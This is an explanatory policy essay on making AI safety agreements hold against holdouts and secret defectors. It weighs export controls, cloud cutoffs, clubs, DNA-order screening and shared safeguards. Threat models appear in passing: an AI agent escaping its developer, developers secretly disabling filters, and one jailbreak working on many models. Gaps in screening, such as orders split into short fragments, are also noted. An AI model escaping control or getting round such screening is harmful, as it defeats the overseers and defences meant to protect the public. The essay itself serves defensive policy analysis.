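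Some producers also broke the Montreal Protocol in secret. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although the protocol required production to have ended. Other scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. Scientists could detect the violation because CFC-11 escapes into air that anyone can sample, but no such measurement would reveal that an AI laboratory had skipped a safety test.

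An AI club would need to withhold something that a holdout wants, most obviously access to customers. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 5% of its revenue. A developer that earns 20% of its revenue in the club's countries should join to keep that revenue, but one that earns only 3% there will stay out. A Chinese developer with a large home market could easily earn that little in the club's countries. Exclusion is also harder to enforce for AI than for refrigerators, which customs officers can stop at the border, because anyone can download a model's weights.

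Clubs should probably not withhold safety information. If members kept a newly discovered jailbreak secret from a careless developer, the punishment would leave that developer's model easier to misuse. Governments would have to run the clubs, since competitors that jointly refuse to deal with a rival risk an antitrust suit.

### Control at a shared supplier

A supplier that everyone depends on can impose a condition on its customers without their agreement. Banks arrange most international payments through SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. It reconnected most of them in 2016, after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program. Iran was under many other sanctions at the time, so it's hard to say how much the disconnection contributed to Iran's decision.

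AI developers also depend on few suppliers. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC has a near monopoly in advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML has an even stronger position in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on these chips. Either company could in principle refuse to serve customers whose chips end up with a developer that omits an agreed safeguard.

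The closest existing measure is the American restriction on exports of advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. But it isn't conditional on safeguards, so it gives Chinese developers no reason to train their models to refuse dangerous requests.

Refusing to supply chips to a holdout mostly just delays it. Suppose a training run takes three months on 20,000 chips, and the holdout can get only 5,000 through old stock and smuggling. If the work divides evenly, the holdout needs twelve months, a delay of nine. But if better methods halve the number of chips required every year, two years later 5,000 will be enough to finish the run in three months. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 Nvidia chips designed to comply with the first American export limits.

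Cloud companies can act faster than chipmakers because they keep the chips and can cut off a customer the same day. But conflicts of interest make them poor enforcers. Google rents out computing power and also develops frontier models. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each has a reason to favor its partner over that partner's competitors. Cloud companies also have less leverage over a developer with its own data centers, such as xAI.

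Any supplier would also need to know which developers were complying, so the problem of verification remains. A supplier can do little about a model whose weights are already public, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

### Too much power in too few hands?

Critics can object that supplier control and clubs concentrate power. The United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan could together decide who may train a frontier model, and they might use safety conditions as a pretext for protecting their own companies. Holdouts that expect this will try to build their own supply, and if they succeed, the suppliers permanently lose their influence. Russia developed its own payment messaging system after Western politicians discussed cutting it off from SWIFT in 2014. China has invested heavily in domestic AI chips, and each new restriction gives it another reason to continue.

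Supporters can reply that China was subsidizing its chip industry long before 2022, so it would want independence anyway. Replacing ASML's machines takes many years, and that delay may be all a safeguard needs. The suppliers and their governments already have and use the power to cut off supply. Published conditions, a right of appeal and automatic restoration of supply would restrain them more than the current arrangements do.

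The reply about time is good if the safeguard only has to cover a dangerous period of a few years, but weak if it has to last indefinitely. The reply about power depends on whether a holdout believes that complying will restore its supply. Iran's experience is discouraging. SWIFT cut off some Iranian banks again in November 2018, after the United States had left the nuclear agreement, even though international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. A Chinese developer might reasonably choose to invest in domestic chips rather than rely on an American promise.

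### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

A company that makes synthetic DNA can refuse a suspicious order no matter which AI model the customer used. Someone who gets help with a pathogen from a model without safeguards still has to make the pathogen, and may need synthetic DNA to do it. In 2017, researchers at the University of Alberta re-created horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail, according to WinBuzzer's *AI Leaders From Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Back DNA Screening* (2026).

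In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, describes how DNA providers screen orders. A provider compares each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Several of the largest providers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have agreed on a common procedure. According to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019), members supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research.

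The consortium's members hold an estimated 80% of the world market. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, infers that about one order in five goes unscreened. Coverage looks much worse when measured by the number of companies. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures can be right, because the large providers mostly screen and some small ones may screen without advertising it.

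DNA providers have much the same problem with defectors as AI developers do. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a provider that skips it can charge less and deliver faster. Many countries don't require providers to screen. *India's DNA synthesis landscape* (Namdeo and Ameneiros, 2026) reports that India has the third-largest number of providers but no dedicated rules for them.

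The earlier example can show what such a defence could add. In it, 468 of 1,000 misusers got help because one of five AI providers had no safeguards. Of these, 168 had tried only one provider and 300 were persistent. Suppose they all need synthetic DNA, and that companies with 80% of the DNA market screen orders and stop 95% of the dangerous ones. If the 168 each choose a company at random, about 40 get their DNA. The 300 all get theirs by shopping around until they find a company that doesn't screen, which brings the total to about 340. If every company screened equally well, and an order that failed at one would fail at all, only about 23 of the 468 would succeed, even though one AI provider still had no safeguards.

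Real screening is much less reliable than that. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which 36 of 38 providers shipped DNA fragments to an invented organization that had no laboratory. The 36 included 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. Together, the fragments could be used to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Someone seeking to misuse DNA would not have needed to find a company that didn't screen, so making the remaining companies screen would have achieved little without better screening methods, particularly for orders split between companies.

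### How the DNA industry deals with its own holdouts

American guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders was voluntary when it first appeared in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy with penalties, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy works through suppliers' customers. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with government-tested software, verify their customers and report suspicious orders.

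A researcher who buys elsewhere can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the lab. New ones must run only jobs that approved software has authorized, except for limited offline use.

This arrangement is a kind of club, since providers that don't screen lose access to federally funded customers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) argue that foreign providers may also adopt screening, even without a treaty, to keep selling to the American market.

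The policy leaves out privately funded buyers, who carry out an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier that serves only these buyers has little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026) reports other criticisms in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that somebody could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules for machines don't cover those already in laboratories, and that there are other ways to modify DNA. The standards agency responsible for much of the work has no guaranteed funding for it.

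A Senate bill introduced in January would extend screening to the whole American market. ARI (2026), which campaigns for the bill, says providers would face audits, including attempts to trick them, and penalties of up to $750,000. Major American providers support a law of this kind. Gammack's reason is that responsible companies will accept the cost if their competitors have to bear it too, as in an assurance game.

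Leaders of AI companies also supported mandatory DNA screening in June, which was easy for them because DNA companies would pay for it. According to WinBuzzer, Stanford microbiologist David Relman responded that screening will sometimes fail, so AI companies must provide other controls. In the example, if the fifth AI developer had blocked as many requests as the others, universal DNA screening would have reduced the number of successful misusers from 23 to about 5.

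Most other dangers have no equivalent of the DNA supplier. A cyberattack doesn't require a rare material, and an AI agent that escapes its developer doesn't have to order anything. For biological threats, Gronvall also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate.

### Making the safeguard cheaper

A developer that stays out of an agreement may still adopt a safeguard if someone else has done the expensive work. The help has to be worth more than the developer gains by omitting the safeguard. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, that gain is 1, whatever its rival does. If shared methods raised the payoff from complying by 2, the developer would do better by 1 if it complied. If they raised it by only 0.5, the developer would still do better by omitting the safeguard.

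Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers copy it, but many cars still lacked the belts until governments made them compulsory. DNA providers can also use a shared safeguard, a screening tool called the Common Mechanism, which an international non-profit developed partly for companies without their own biosecurity experts.

AI developers could share test methods, reports of accidents and techniques for making models refuse. Felstead gives the example of OpenAI and Anthropic, which evaluated each other's models in a joint exercise in 2025. They used only models that were already public, possibly because of antitrust concerns. Evaluating unreleased models together would be more useful, because a developer could fix the problems its rival found before release.

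Sharing a basic method with the least careful developer can do more good than perfecting the best developer's safeguards. Suppose a persistent misuser tries five providers once each, and four of them independently block 95% of requests while the fifth blocks none. Raising the four to 99% would still not stop this person. Leaving them at 95% and getting the fifth to block 60% would stop the person 49% of the time. Zakaria and colleagues similarly warn that smaller DNA companies may give up on screening altogether if regulators demand the most advanced methods immediately.

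Cheaper safety methods would still leave a six-month pause expensive, and they do little for an open-weight model if users can remove the safeguard. Better ways of filtering dangerous material out of training data would help an open-weight developer more. When developers use the same methods, their models can also have the same weaknesses, so that one jailbreak works on all of them.

A leading developer can also delay a risky release, which reduces the harm when other developers omit safeguards. Security researchers have long delayed publishing software flaws in a similar way. Google's Project Zero normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Anthropic applied the same idea to Mythos, a model that finds flaws, by withholding it from general release and giving defenders early access.

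A software fix still protects people after a rival releases a model without safeguards, unlike a model's refusal to help attackers. Suppose a new model can find 6,000 serious flaws, and defenders with early access can fix 1,000 a month. If the developer releases the model immediately, attackers can start with all 6,000. After a four-month delay, 2,000 remain, and if a holdout catches up after six months, its model finds none of the original flaws. But a fix protects only those who install it, and later models will find flaws that this one missed.

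### Which defectors can each design handle?

The table compares the five designs. A leading developer here means one that is ahead of the others and openly omits the safeguard.

| Design | Lagging holdout | Secret defector | Leading developer | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum membership | Can work for a slowdown shorter than its lag | Counts as a member | Usually prevents agreement | No effect on existing copies |
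| Club | Works if it needs the members' customers | Needs verification | Weak if members need its products | May deter the next release |
| Supplier control | Slows it further | Needs verification | Strong if it depends on new chips | May slow the next model |
| Downstream defences | Work, with time to prepare | Work without detecting it | Work, but with little or no warning | Work |
| Cheaper safeguards and delayed releases | Reduce its costs and give defenders time | Reduce the temptation to cheat | Reduce its costs but can't make it wait | Help if users can't easily remove the safeguard |

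Clubs are weakest against a leading developer because punishing that developer would require members to give up the best model, and their own companies would complain. Supplier control is much stronger against a leading developer, since staying ahead usually takes a steady supply of new chips. Only downstream defences and fixes made in time still help after an open-weight release.

Downstream defences also work without anyone finding out who defected. A DNA company can refuse an order without knowing whether the customer used a stolen model, a downloaded one, or one whose developer secretly switched off its filters. But these defences help least when a leading developer fails to contain its own agents. Outsiders then have to rely mainly on their own computer security and on someone being able to make the developer stop.
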